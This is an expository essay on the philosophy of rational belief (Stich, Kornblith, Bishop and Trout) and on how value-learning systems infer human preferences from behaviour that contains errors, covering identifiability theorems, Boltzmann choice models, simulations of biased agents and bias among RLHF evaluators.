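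Lycan thought evolution was unlikely to have given us a way of forming beliefs that worked much better than aiming at truth, because people's lives vary too much for evolution to fit useful falsehoods to each of them. Stich suspected that evolution hadn't made us especially good at finding truth either, but agreed that this was an empirical question and that neither of them had much evidence on it.

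In *True Belief is not Instrumentally Valuable* (2010), the philosopher Chase Wrenn argues that the truth of a belief isn't what makes acting on it succeed. Acting on a true belief can fail. You may correctly believe that aspirin will cure your headache, but take a sugar pill that a prankster has put in the bottle. Wrenn calls a belief about how to reach a goal *helpful* if acting on it would achieve that goal. Most helpful beliefs may be true, but a false one can be helpful by luck. Since acting on a helpful belief succeeds whether or not the belief is true, Wrenn concludes that its truth doesn't cause the success. He compares truth to the colour of a brand of sturdy blue hammers. The colour is a sign that a hammer is good, but the hammer drives nails because it is sturdy.

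Wrenn's argument seems to prove too much. We can call a hammer *effective* if swinging it would drive in the nail. Most effective hammers are sturdy, but a flimsy one may be effective if the wood is soft. An effective hammer will drive in the nail whether or not it is sturdy, so by the same reasoning sturdiness would be as useless as blueness. But "effective" and "helpful" describe success without explaining it, and a hammer's sturdiness or a belief's truth can still be part of the explanation.

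### Ways of thinking as tools

Stich proposes that we judge ways of thinking as we judge tools, by how well they bring about what their users value. In a passage Kornblith quotes, Stich compares two ways of thinking by calculating the expected utility of each for the person who would use it. He counts only what she values for its own sake, such as health, happiness or the well-being of her children. The way of thinking with the higher expected utility is better for her.

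He also compares a way of thinking only with *feasible* alternatives, ones that people could use under whatever constraints matter for the purpose. Before we criticise someone's reasoning, we have to show that she could have used a method that would have served her better. Nobody could finish checking all their beliefs against each other, so that method doesn't count. But the man at the roulette table could easily learn that his number is no more likely to come up than before, and he would probably save money. The common answer about Linda does no harm in a laboratory, so to criticise the rule of thumb behind it, we would have to consider the rule's other effects, such as leading students to choose the worse bet on a sequence of dice.

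Judging a way of thinking by its consequences is a more demanding test than comparing an answer with probability theory, and it could lead to a different conclusion. Someone who relies on resemblance may make quick decisions that are good enough for almost everything she cares about. A psychologist could accept that such a person got the problem wrong and still decide that she shouldn't change how she thinks.

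Stich's account makes the quality of reasoning depend on people's values and circumstances. Suppose a woman who gathers mushrooms to eat concludes that any mushroom she doesn't recognise is poisonous. She will have many false beliefs, but she will probably live longer. The same rule would be a poor one for a botanist who wants to find out which mushrooms are poisonous. On Stich's account, the forager could call the rule good and the botanist could call it bad without either being mistaken.

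Most people could protect themselves without the false beliefs, though. The woman could believe that an unfamiliar mushroom is probably safe and still refuse to eat it, because a small chance of death outweighs a free meal. Decision theory separates how likely something is from how much it matters, so someone who can use that distinction can be both accurate and cautious. Stich's rule has an advantage for people who would become careless if they believed the risk was small.

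Edward Stein objected that if what counts as rational can differ from person to person, nobody can distinguish good reasoning from bad. Labinaz thinks this is unfair, because whether a method gets someone what she values doesn't depend on her opinion of it, and a gambler who loves his rule can still go bankrupt. Stich also applies the same test to everyone, which is why the philosopher Michael Bishop has called him a "methodological monist." Labinaz does object that the test is hard to apply when people work on the same problem with different goals, because it doesn't determine which of their methods is better overall. Stich would answer that no method has to be better overall, since which one is better depends on the goal.

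Cohen suggested that people may value different possible worlds but have only one actual world to know. Stich thought Cohen had a point, and admitted that he didn't know what his relativism implied about the world itself. One answer is that different ways of thinking can suit people who live in the same world, as a road map suits a driver and a map of footpaths suits a walker. But both maps have to put the river in the right place, so the comparison gives more support to choosing different things to find out than to being indifferent to truth.

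### Choosing a toaster

Kornblith argues that anyone who values anything at all has a reason to want true beliefs. Suppose you have to choose between two toasters. You work out what would happen if you bought each one, decide how much you value those results, and do the arithmetic. The answer is useful only if you are right about the toasters, your own values and the sums. If your mind formed beliefs to make you happy instead of to get things right, you would believe whatever pleased you most about the toasters, and you might buy the worse one.

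This objection to Stich's standard is too quick. Stich judges a way of thinking by all its results, including the burnt toast, and not by how pleasant its beliefs are. If pleasant beliefs led you to buy bad toasters, they would probably make you less happy, and the way of thinking that produced them would fail his test. A way of thinking that passed would have to be fairly accurate about toasters. Kornblith assumed that minds good at producing happiness would have mostly false beliefs, because otherwise Stich's proposal would be uninteresting. Kornblith's argument may therefore show that the proposal is less radical than it sounds, not that it defeats itself.

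Stich could say that a shopper needs TRUE* beliefs about toasters instead of true ones. Kornblith acknowledges that Stich would dispute his assumption about truth, but he doesn't answer that argument. The shopper will do equally well with TRUE* beliefs if TRUTH* differs from truth only about what Thales drank, but she will buy the wrong toaster if TRUTH* swaps the two toasters. She therefore has a reason to want beliefs about the toasters that are true, or that have some other property that agrees with truth about them.

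Stich's own thought experiment has the same requirement. The Genie tells us what each change to our minds would lead to, and we could not choose sensibly if he lied. Miščević (1991) finds a similar difficulty in the claim that truth is worthless. If the truth of this claim would be good for us, then at least one truth matters, and the claim is false. But Stich could make the small concession that one truth is useful and keep his more cautious claim that having true beliefs isn't always the best way to reach our goals.

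These points count against Stich's strongest claim, that most of us would find no value of any kind in having true beliefs, because we need true beliefs, or something very close to them, to compare the consequences of different ways of thinking. But the points don't refute his standard, which judges ways of thinking by those consequences. An owner who judges her business by its profits needs accurate accounts, but that doesn't mean she runs it to have accurate accounts. Similarly, someone can use true beliefs to work out which way of thinking would serve her best, and then choose one that sometimes gives her false beliefs.

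The argument does reduce how much good reasoning can vary. If everyone needs to be right about the likely results of their actions, a way of thinking that usually predicts those results wrongly will be bad for almost anyone. People can still differ over which subjects are worth getting right and how much accuracy to give up for speed. Kornblith himself takes speed into account, because an accurate answer that comes too late is of little use.

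Stich's standard has a more serious problem with the other half of the calculation, what people value. Harman and Goldman suggested that the argument against caring whether our beliefs are true would work equally well against caring whether our desires come true. Stich answered that a Genie who gave us more true beliefs would change our minds rather than grant wishes by changing the world. The equivalent for desires would be a Genie who made us want what we already have, which few people find tempting.

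The objection can also be made about how we interpret desires. To say what would satisfy a person's desire for water, we need a mapping from desires to conditions in the world, and we inherited the usual mapping just as we inherited the one for beliefs. If nobody has a reason to prefer truth to TRUTH*, it is hard to see why pragmatists should count what satisfies her desires rather than what SATISFIES* them. Stich's answer about changing desires doesn't help, because this version is about how to interpret the desires she already has. If he replies that she obviously cares about getting what she wants, as we ordinarily understand it, he has accepted the usual mapping for desires without further defence. Someone who cares about truth could ask to do the same for beliefs.

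### Keeping reliability as the standard

Kornblith also objects that Stich leaves no way to judge reasoning apart from its consequences. If you could secure world peace by believing something against all the evidence, it would be worth doing, but you would still have reasoned badly. Stich's account doesn't allow for this, because a way of thinking that achieved so much of what you value would count as better reasoning. Stich could accept this result and reply that he wants to know how people should think, whether or not we call it good reasoning.

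Bishop and the philosopher J. D. Trout tried to keep the practical purpose of Stich's project without giving up truth. In their 2005 book, *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, they defend *strategic reliabilism*. On this view, people reason well when they spend their limited time and attention on problems that matter and solve them with methods that give accurate answers in many different situations. What people value affects which problems matter, but not which answers are correct. For example, a doctor has good reason to spend more time on a patient's cancer than on his cold, but she should want an accurate diagnosis of both.

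Stich asked Goldman why anyone should prefer methods that reliably produce true beliefs to ones that reliably produce TRUE* beliefs, and the same question applies here. The toaster example suggests an answer. Someone with TRUE* beliefs about matters that affect her decisions would do worse wherever the difference between true and TRUE* led her to the wrong choice. This is a pragmatic reason to judge methods by truth, which isn't itself a pragmatic standard, and Stich could accept it as advice for most occasions.

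The two standards would still lead to different judgments about a patient who overestimates her chance of recovery, sleeps better as a result, and has no decisions left to make about her treatment. Bishop and Trout would say that her belief is good for her but that she has misjudged the odds. Stich would ask whether any other way of thinking open to her would get her more of what she values, and if none would, he would not criticize hers. A psychologist needs a standard of accuracy to call her estimate a mistake, and he also needs to know what she cares about before deciding whether to correct it.

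## Proofs that behaviour alone does not separate values from errors

A value learner is a computer system that infers what people want from what they do or say, usually so that it can help them get it. It lacks the lifetime of dealing with people that helps a psychologist interpret what a patient says she cares about. A system that copied someone's behaviour would also copy her mistakes, but one that works out what she was trying to do may be able to do it better, or in a place she has never been. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), engineers have used this approach to guide self-driving cars in conditions the demonstrations didn't cover.

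To infer what people want from their behaviour, the system needs an assumption about how well they pursue it. The same action can come from different wants, as with the driver who may have mistaken the brake for the accelerator. Most value learners assume that people choose what is best for them, apart from random slips. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) examines what a system could learn without such an assumption.

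### Every want fits every behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person using three terms. Her *reward function* gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1 for how much she values doing it there. Her *policy* specifies what she does in every situation. Her *planner* turns a reward function into a policy, and includes everything that affects how she acts on her values, such as skill, false beliefs, forgetfulness and bias. A planner *p* and a reward function *R* are compatible with a policy π if *p*(*R*) = π.

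The proofs also assume that the system already knows the person's whole policy, including what she would do in situations that never arise, so more observation can't help. The system's only remaining task is to split the policy into a planner and a reward function.

For any policy and any reward function, some planner would turn that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same policy. Suppose a woman eats in a canteen on 100 days and takes cake on 88 of them and fruit on 12. Her choices are compatible with loving cake, hating it, or caring only about the colour of the plates. Whatever a system then does for her, its loss under some reward function is at least half the greatest loss possible.

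### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists also have many theories that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. By this measure, three absurd explanations of the woman's lunches are very simple:

- *She is fully rational.* Her reward function gives 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, and her planner picks the action with the highest reward. She wanted cake on exactly the 88 days when she took it, and fruit on the other 12.
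- *She is perfectly anti-rational.* Her reward function gives −1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, and her planner picks the lowest reward. She wanted the other dish every day and never got it.
- *She is indifferent.* Her reward function gives 0 to everything, and her planner would produce the same behaviour whatever she wanted.

Each explanation consists of her policy and a few extra lines of code. No compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy, because running the planner on the reward function produces the policy. So all three are close to the simplest explanation. In a talk on the result, Armstrong says that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to be those in which people are fully rational. A preference for simplicity can therefore lead to the same conclusion as the strictest form of charity, without any argument about what "belief" means.

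This misleads the system only if the correct explanation is more complex, which Armstrong and Mindermann argue but don't prove. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to include many such details. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes, and nobody has found a simple method for deciding.

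These points show that the correct explanation is complex, but not that it is more complex than the policy. The policy also contains the difference between chocolate and wine, since it is a difference in what people do. Perhaps the shortest way to describe people's behaviour is to describe what they want and how they pursue it, just as the shortest way to describe how the planets move is to give a few laws and starting positions. The absurd explanations would then be slightly longer than the correct one.

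Even so, simplicity would do little to rule out the opposite of the correct explanation. If we reverse every value in the woman's reward function and have her planner pursue the lowest values instead of the highest, she behaves exactly as before. A program that looks for the lowest number is no harder to write than one that looks for the highest. One explanation may be a few symbols shorter, but which one can depend on the programming language, which is a poor basis for deciding what someone wants. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem either, since the indifferent planner, for example, takes hardly any longer to run than the policy.

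*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* contrasts theories about preferences with theories in physics. If two physical theories make exactly the same predictions, we can use either without harm. Two explanations of the woman's lunches may also predict them equally well, but a system designed to help her still has to choose which dish to bring.

### Cake, fruit and the Boltzmann model

The random slips in most value learners follow the *Boltzmann model*, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e raised to the power of its value times a number called the rationality parameter. If that parameter is zero, the person chooses at random. The higher it is, the more reliably she chooses what she values most. With two options, the model implies that

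ln(chance of cake ÷ chance of fruit) = rationality × (value of cake − value of fruit).

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives the model from the assumption that people do well enough on average and are otherwise as unpredictable as possible. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes it as the standard model for training language models on people's choices between answers, and points out that the model treats departures from what people value as uniform noise rather than systematic bias.

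The woman takes cake 88% of the time, and ln(0.88 ÷ 0.12) is about 2. Any two numbers whose product is 2 will therefore explain her choices, including these:

| Rationality | Value of cake minus value of fruit | Chance of taking cake |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 88% |
| −2 | −1 | 88% |

If her rationality is 2 or 0.5, she prefers cake, but how strongly she prefers it differs greatly between the two. The difference matters if cake costs more or if someone else wants the last slice. If her rationality is −2, she prefers fruit but tends to choose what she likes less.

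Watching more lunches won't settle the question. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short general proof. If two possible worlds produce the same records but call for different actions, a procedure's chances of acting correctly in each add up to at most one, so in at least one of them it will be wrong at least half the time. Adding a third dish helps only a little. If the woman takes cake over soup 98% of the time, cake's lead over soup is about twice its lead over fruit, but that is true in all three rows of the table, so it doesn't distinguish them.

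Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if people follow the Boltzmann model, a designer who assumes the wrong level of rationality will still rank their options correctly, as long as both the assumed and true levels are positive. This guarantee covers no other mistake in the model, and a designer who assumes that people always choose optimally has no such guarantee for any mistake.

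This result applies to a system that has the person's exact choice probabilities. When a system has only a few choices to learn from, the rationality it assumes matters more, and *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) concludes that overestimating it is particularly harmful. For example, a system might start by giving equal probability to a one-unit preference for cake and a one-unit preference for fruit, then see the woman take fruit once. If it assumes a rationality of 5, the preference for fruit becomes about 148 times as likely as the preference for cake, compared with only about 1.6 times if it assumes 0.5.

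So within the Boltzmann model, we can rank a person's values correctly by assuming only that people are more likely to choose what they value more, which is a very weak form of charity. But the model assumes much more than that. If the cake stands at the front of the counter, its position might add 3 to the right-hand side of the equation. If the woman's rationality is 1 and she prefers fruit by one unit, the total is then −1 + 3 = 2, and she will take cake 88% of the time. A system using the plain Boltzmann model would conclude that she prefers cake. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes the same general point, that noise can't account for all the ways people fail to act optimally.

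### Rules of interpretation as limits on planners

Designers can use any of the rules for interpreting people to limit which planners a value learner considers.

Strict charity limits the system to planners that are close to optimal. This rules out the negative rationality and the pull of the nearest dish, so the system concludes that the woman prefers cake. Strict charity presupposes that people rarely make systematic errors, which the experiments on reasoning give reason to doubt. It also allows the explanation that she wanted to do everything she ever did, including dropping her tray. To exclude that explanation, designers need to restrict the wants that the system can attribute to her as well as the planners, as Lewis did when he required that Karl should mostly desire what he ought to. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) proposes inferring some of a person's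 values from that person's other values, assuming that they are rationally related. If the woman values her health and knows that fruit is good for it, she has some reason to value fruit.

Even if we correctly assume that people are nearly optimal, some ambiguity remains when they act in several steps. If the woman walks across town to a bakery, she may want the cake, or she may want to take each step along the way. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that value can shift between an outcome and the situations leading up to it without changing what she does. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that the logarithm of the probability of each of her actions is a reward function that always fits. If the bakery moves, a system that has learned to value the steps might send her to the old address.

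Minimal rationality allows a much wider range of planners. It requires the woman to do some of the things that would get her what she wants and avoid enough of the things that wouldn't. This excludes the anti-rational planner, and also the indifferent one if her wants must affect what she does. The rule requires very few assumptions about people, but the system can't use it to work out which dish to bring, because she could choose sensibly in the rest of her life and still take the wrong lunch on 88 days out of 100.

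Under the principle of humanity, the system considers planners that make the errors humans are known to make. If psychologists had measured the pull of the nearest dish and found that it was 3, the system could subtract it, conclude that the woman prefers fruit, and help her get fruit even though she usually fails to choose it. *Human irrationality* (2021) proves that a system can learn more about a person's wants from the choices of some irrational planners than from those of a fully rational one, if it knows what the irrational planners are. A fully rational woman who preferred cake would always take it, however slight her preference. If she follows the Boltzmann model with a known degree of rationality, how often she chooses cake shows how much more she likes it.

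The principle of humanity presupposes a theory of human error. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that nobody could have derived that theory from behaviour alone. If an experimenter moves fruit to the front, where it is easier to reach, and a woman switches to it, the experimenter has shown that position affects her choice. She may be making a mistake, or she may care more about not having to reach than about what she eats. The experimenter can call her choice a mistake only with some prior view of what people want.

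The similarity account suggests using planners like the designer's own. The designer imagines taking cake on 88 days and asks what would have made her do it. This would help explain why people often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, which Armstrong and Mindermann think needs explaining. Their theorem applies to human observers too, so they infer that people must share assumptions not learned from observation, which they call *normative assumptions*. But if a designer builds in her own planner, the system will misread users who differ from her. For example, a designer whose own choices never depend on where a dish stands will think that the woman loves cake.

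All four rules presuppose that the woman has a reward function, an assumption that *The Specification Trap* (2025) describes as a normative commitment disguised as a modelling choice. The theorem supports Davidson and Lewis insofar as it shows that an interpreter needs assumptions about how people's wants lead to their actions, but it doesn't show that the interpreter must assume people are rational.

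### What newer proofs add

Recent work applies similar reasoning to beliefs and to people who are still learning. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how much uncertainty remains about an agent's model of the world, as well as its rewards, after its behaviour has been observed. The woman may take cake because she thinks the fruit is unripe. If so, she will change her mind when someone tells her it is ripe.

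Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider someone like a newcomer to the canteen who doesn't yet know which dishes she likes. If we assume only that her average loss from choosing the wrong dish shrinks towards zero, a system can do nearly as well as she does by recommending whatever she took last time, but no method is guaranteed to find out how much better her favourite is than the others. If she instead follows the Boltzmann model with a known rationality, and her opinions of the dishes become accurate quickly enough, the frequencies of her choices reveal their relative values. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore assume that people will learn to choose well, rather than that they already do.

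Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study someone who reasons perfectly from distorted experience. Suppose the cake in a canteen is good half the time, but a woman who eats there perceives 40% of the bad slices as good, so the cake seems good to her 70% of the time. She will behave exactly like an unbiased person in a canteen where the cake is good 70% of the time, and no one can tell from her choices alone which of the two she is.

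The result is different for confirmation bias, where the more the woman expects a slice to be good, the more likely she is to perceive a bad one as good. An experimenter can test for this by serving her a long run of bad slices. An unbiased person would eventually give up on cake, but a biased one who was confident enough at the start would probably keep taking it. Biechy and colleagues prove that this test can be made as reliable as one likes for people who start out confident enough. It can fail for biases that don't depend on expectations. For example, if the woman perceives some good slices as bad but never a bad one as good, a run of bad slices affects her as it would an unbiased person. It is still unknown whether her choices alone could reveal confirmation bias.

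This doesn't contradict the 2018 theorem. The system in that theorem is already given what the woman would do if someone served her a run of bad slices, and it still can't separate her wants from her errors. The experiment works because Biechy and colleagues assume that she wants good cake, that she draws the right conclusions from what she perceives, and that she has either this particular bias or none. Without those assumptions, it would also be possible that she keeps taking the cake because she likes it stale.

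### Asking people, or looking inside them

The system could also ask the woman which dish she prefers. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* lists reliable statements of preference among the things that can distinguish two such worlds. But speaking is also behaviour, so a complete policy includes her answers. If her planner reverses what she says as well as what she chooses, she would say "I prefer cake" when she prefers fruit. The system would have to interpret her reply too, as the experimenter would with the student and the cards.

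Another possible way to separate a person's values from her errors is to look at how she reaches her decisions. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that he can beat only with a pair of tens. Bob has been betting confidently, but Alice doesn't fold. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that he probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confident betting that he does have them. Her action is the same in both cases, but the reasoning behind it is different.

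If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code to see which calculation she performs, provided that a variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning. Brain states don't have labels, so a scientist who examined Alice's brain to find out what she wants would need a way of ascribing content to its states, including which are about the cards, which are about Bob, and which represent winning.

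## Experiments with systems that learn values from people who err

To test a value learner, an experimenter has to compare what it infers with what the person really wants, which she can't determine from behaviour any more than the system can. Most researchers avoid this problem by simulating people. They write a program with certain preferences and a certain bias, run it, and check whether the learner recovers those preferences. Others give real people a goal to pursue, or ask onlookers what someone seems to want.

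### Temptation and the doughnut shop

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) studied people who give in to temptation. Many people would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30. One explanation is *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward loses much of its appeal over the first days of waiting and little more after that. If we divide each sum by one plus the number of days' delay, $100 today beats $110 tomorrow by 100 to 55, but $110 in 31 days beats $100 in 30 by about 3.4 to 3.2. Someone who discounts this way plans to wait for the larger sum, then changes her mind when the smaller one becomes available.

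In a simulation by Evans and colleagues, Alice sets out for a vegetarian cafe but goes into a doughnut shop on the way, while Beth takes a longer route to the cafe that avoids the shop. A system that assumes rational choice with random slips can explain these walks only if the slips are large. Their system also allowed for the possibility that a person discounts hyperbolically, with or without foreseeing it, or has false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed noodle shop is open. One of its explanations was that Alice prefers the cafe, since she set out for it, but not by enough to resist a nearby doughnut.

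The two kinds of system disagree most about someone who usually gives in. After observing a person who chose doughnuts twice and the cafe once, the new system put the probability that she preferred the cafe at 59%. A system that ignored hyperbolic discounting concluded that she preferred doughnuts. Of 50 people who judged the same three walks, 54% said she preferred the cafe. Evans and colleagues count this as agreement with their system, but with so few people it is indistinguishable from an even split. (They give a margin of 7 percentage points, which is about one standard error; the usual 95% margin would be about 14.)

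Another of their experiments supports them better. They told 120 people that the walker knew the area and showed them earlier walks that suggested a preference for the cafe. These people rated explanations that mentioned temptation highest, whether the walker gave in to it or avoided it. People without this background more often mentioned false beliefs or a simple preference for one shop.

These experiments test whether a system interprets people as other people do, as the principle of humanity would recommend, but the onlookers could be wrong too. The system also assumes that Alice *really* prefers what she would choose if delay made no difference. Someone who loves doughnuts might say that Alice's real preference is the one she has at the shop door. Evans and colleagues mention a man who smokes every day but wants to quit and regrets each cigarette. A system could predict his smoking very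 well without inferring that he wants to stop. His regret, rather than how often he smokes, provides some evidence about which of his choices are mistakes.

### When the system assumes the wrong bias

Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan simulated a wider range of errors in *Human irrationality*. They started from the standard formula for planning, in which an action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what is likely to follow. By changing one part of the formula at a time, they created simulated people who were short-sighted, too optimistic, too afraid of losses, or convinced they could control random events. These simulated people acted in small artificial worlds, and a learner tried to work out what they wanted.

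When the learner assumed the Boltzmann model, in which people choose well apart from random noise, it often did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because she never considers the large one further away. The learner assumes that she considered both, and infers that the near reward is worth almost as much to her as the far one. In many cases, knowing what kind of error a person made was enough for the learner to do better, even if it was wrong about how strong the error was.

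Some biases helped the learner when it had the right model of them. Chan and colleagues simulated a driver with one of four sets of values, which differed in how much he cared about speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever his values were, so his driving revealed almost nothing about his values. A driver who planned only three steps ahead also merged if he cared little about speed, but he left the road to overtake if he cared a lot. His driving gave the learner about half the information it needed to identify his values.

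So a learner can benefit from information that someone is short-sighted, but it needs a source for that information. Chan and colleagues say they used simulations partly because they couldn't have checked the results with real people. If they had asked people to state their values, the same unknown biases might have distorted the answers.

### Learning the bias from data

Since nobody has a complete list of human errors, a designer might hope that the system could learn them. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. To illustrate the danger of guessing which bias a person has, they describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline after several late nights. She underestimated the work, but a system that attributes her behaviour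 to hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys writing through the night and delete the draft so that she can do it again.

Shah and colleagues simulated people moving around a grid on which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One kind of person planned perfectly, five others each had a different bias, and a noisy version of each of these six brought the total to twelve. The learning systems used a neural network to model how a person plans. One system trained the network on tasks where the person's wants were given, then used it to infer wants in new tasks. Another learned the planning and the wants together without being given any wants, starting from a network trained to imitate a perfectly rational person. Shah and colleagues also tested this second approach without the rational starting point.

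They scored each system by having it plan from the wants it had inferred and measuring how much of the available reward it obtained. They also tested how well each system predicted a person's moves on grids with the walls rearranged. The table gives the percentages.

| What the system assumed or learned | Reward obtained, average for all twelve kinds of person | Reward obtained, perfect planner | Moves predicted, perfect planner |
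|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed perfect rationality | 67 | 87 | 61 |
| Assumed the Boltzmann model | 80 | 74 | 60 |
| Learned the planner from tasks with known wants | 90 | 87 | 62 |
| Learned both, starting from a rational planner | 86 | 89 | 64 |
| Learned both, with no rational starting point | 3 | 3 | 72 |

Both successful methods needed help beyond the observed behaviour. The first was given what people wanted in some tasks. The second used a mild form of charity, much like Dennett's, which started by assuming that people were rational and revised that assumption to fit what they did. The system with neither kind of help predicted moves best but was the worst at inferring their goals. It had learned a combination of planner and wants that fitted the behaviour, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, but the wants were useless to anyone trying to act on them.

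Learning the bias also had a drawback, because the neural network planned less precisely than a conventional program. When Shah and colleagues instead used an exact planner that assumed near-rationality, the system obtained 98% of the reward when the person was perfectly rational. It also did better than the learning systems for every biased person whose behaviour contained no random noise, perhaps because most of these people eventually reached the best square, even if by an odd route. But for a person who was rational apart from random noise, the exact planner's score fell to 9%, while both learning systems scored 91%. The harm done by wrongly assuming near-rationality therefore depends on the kind of error the person makes.

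### How accurate the model has to be

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, showed that a slightly wrong model of people can, in the worst case, lead to very wrong conclusions about their values. For any set of recorded actions, they could construct an imaginary person who behaved almost exactly as the model predicted but whose values were far from those the system would infer. They made this person depart from the model at precisely the recorded actions, a pattern they thought unlikely in practice.

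Hong and colleagues also proved a more hopeful result, which assumes that increasing the value of an option never makes a person turn away from it. If she prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, making chocolate more rewarding won't lead her to choose vanilla. Under a precise version of this condition, the expected squared error in the inferred values is at most a constant times the divergence between the model's predictions and her behaviour. Halving the divergence then halves the limit on the error, so better psychology would make value learning more reliable. They admit that some simple navigation problems violate the condition.

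Hong and colleagues then collected data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The system had to infer the pad's location from how people flew. Many players didn't allow enough for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. A system that assumes skilled flying could mistake where they crashed for where they wanted to land. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players and gradually mixed its behaviour into the system's model of a skilled pilot. The more the model flew like the players, the more accurately the system located the pad.

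Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate worked out when a wrong model of how people choose is harmless. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proved that a system using the Boltzmann model will still identify the best actions if people take every action at least sometimes and the best ones most often. But *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) proved that even a tiny error about how steeply people discount the future can, in the worst case, make the inferred values almost unrelated to the real ones.

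The woman in the canteen who prefers fruit but usually takes the nearer cake fails the first condition. The second result seems to contradict Hong and colleagues, who found that a small error about discounting has a small effect. But their finding assumes that only one set of values best fits a person's behaviour, which Skalse and Abate say is false in most real cases. Several sets can fit equally well, and some that are interchangeable at one discount rate lead to very different choices at another. The Lunar Lander experiment also left only one number unknown, the position of the pad. A system that has to discover everything a person cares about can go wrong in many more ways.

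### Charity towards the people who rate chatbots

Many developers train language models on people's comparisons. An evaluator reads two answers to the same question and picks the one they think is better. A second program learns from many such choices to score answers, and the developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. The scoring program usually relies on the Boltzmann model, with two answers in place of cake and fruit. This is charitable because it assumes that evaluators tend to choose the better answer and that their mistakes are random.

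Suppose two answers are equally accurate but one sounds more confident, and evaluators choose the confident one 73% of the time. The scoring program will rate it higher, and the language model will learn to sound confident. That is the right result if evaluators value a confident tone for its own sake, but not if the tone misled them about which answer was more accurate. The program treats the bias as a preference in either case, and collecting more comparisons doesn't correct this, because random mistakes cancel out over thousands of choices while a shared bias only becomes easier to measure.

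A developer could assume that evaluators are less rational when they compare answers that differ in tone. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, as its title indicates, changes the assumed rationality to deal with bias. When an evaluator is suspected of choosing an answer because it sounds confident, that choice then counts for less, but it still counts in favour of confidence. Someone also has to decide which choices to suspect.

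Evaluators may also make different mistakes. One might pick the more accurate answer 90% of the time, while another picks the longer answer 90% of the time. When the more accurate answer is the shorter one, the first evaluator chooses it 90% of the time and the second 10%. If the program pools equal numbers of their choices, each answer gets 50%, although neither evaluator thought they were equally good. Tracking who made each choice would reveal two consistent patterns, but not which evaluator was making a mistake, since some readers may really want longer answers.

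A developer could include questions with known answers among the comparisons and measure how much a confident tone raises each evaluator's chance of choosing a false answer. The developer could then subtract that effect when the same evaluator judges questions whose answers nobody has checked. Shah and colleagues did something similar when they told their system what people wanted in some tasks. The correction assumes that the evaluator wants true answers and that tone affects her equally on both kinds of question. The comparisons alone don't establish the first assumption, but an evaluator could confirm it by withdrawing her choice when she learns that the answer was false.

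### Predicting errors without recognising them

A designer might instead hope to get a theory of human error from a program that has learned to predict people. Marcel Binz and colleagues introduced such a program, called Centaur, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They further trained an existing language model on data from 160 psychology experiments, written out in ordinary language and covering more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. Centaur then did better than existing cognitive models at predicting the choices of participants left out of its training data.

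Whalen, in *Groundbreaking new AI trained on psychology studies can predict human behavior*, reports that most of the data came from educated people in industrialised Western countries, and that the team plans to quadruple the data and include a broader range of people. Since people elsewhere may make somewhat different errors, a value learner that relied on the current model could misread them. Binz says that other researchers still need to validate it.

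Better data on people's choices would improve the predictions but wouldn't by itself show which choices are mistakes. Suppose that a program like Centaur correctly predicts that most people who read about Linda will rank "feminist bank teller" as more probable than "bank teller". Psychologists call that ranking a mistake because it breaks a rule of probability, and the rule isn't in the record of people's choices. The choices alone give no more reason to call the common answer an error than the rare one. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that this would be true even if the program predicted every choice perfectly.

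An accurate predictor could still help someone identify errors. It could predict that a person will plan to wait for $110 and then take $100 on the day, or that she will change her answer about Linda after someone explains the rule. Such reversals suggest that one of the two choices is a mistake. But predicting a reversal doesn't show which choice is mistaken, because people also change their minds for the worse, as when Stich and Nisbett's argument about coins made some people doubt what they had rightly believed about the gambler's fallacy. We need some reason to trust the later choice, the calmer one, or the one made with more information.

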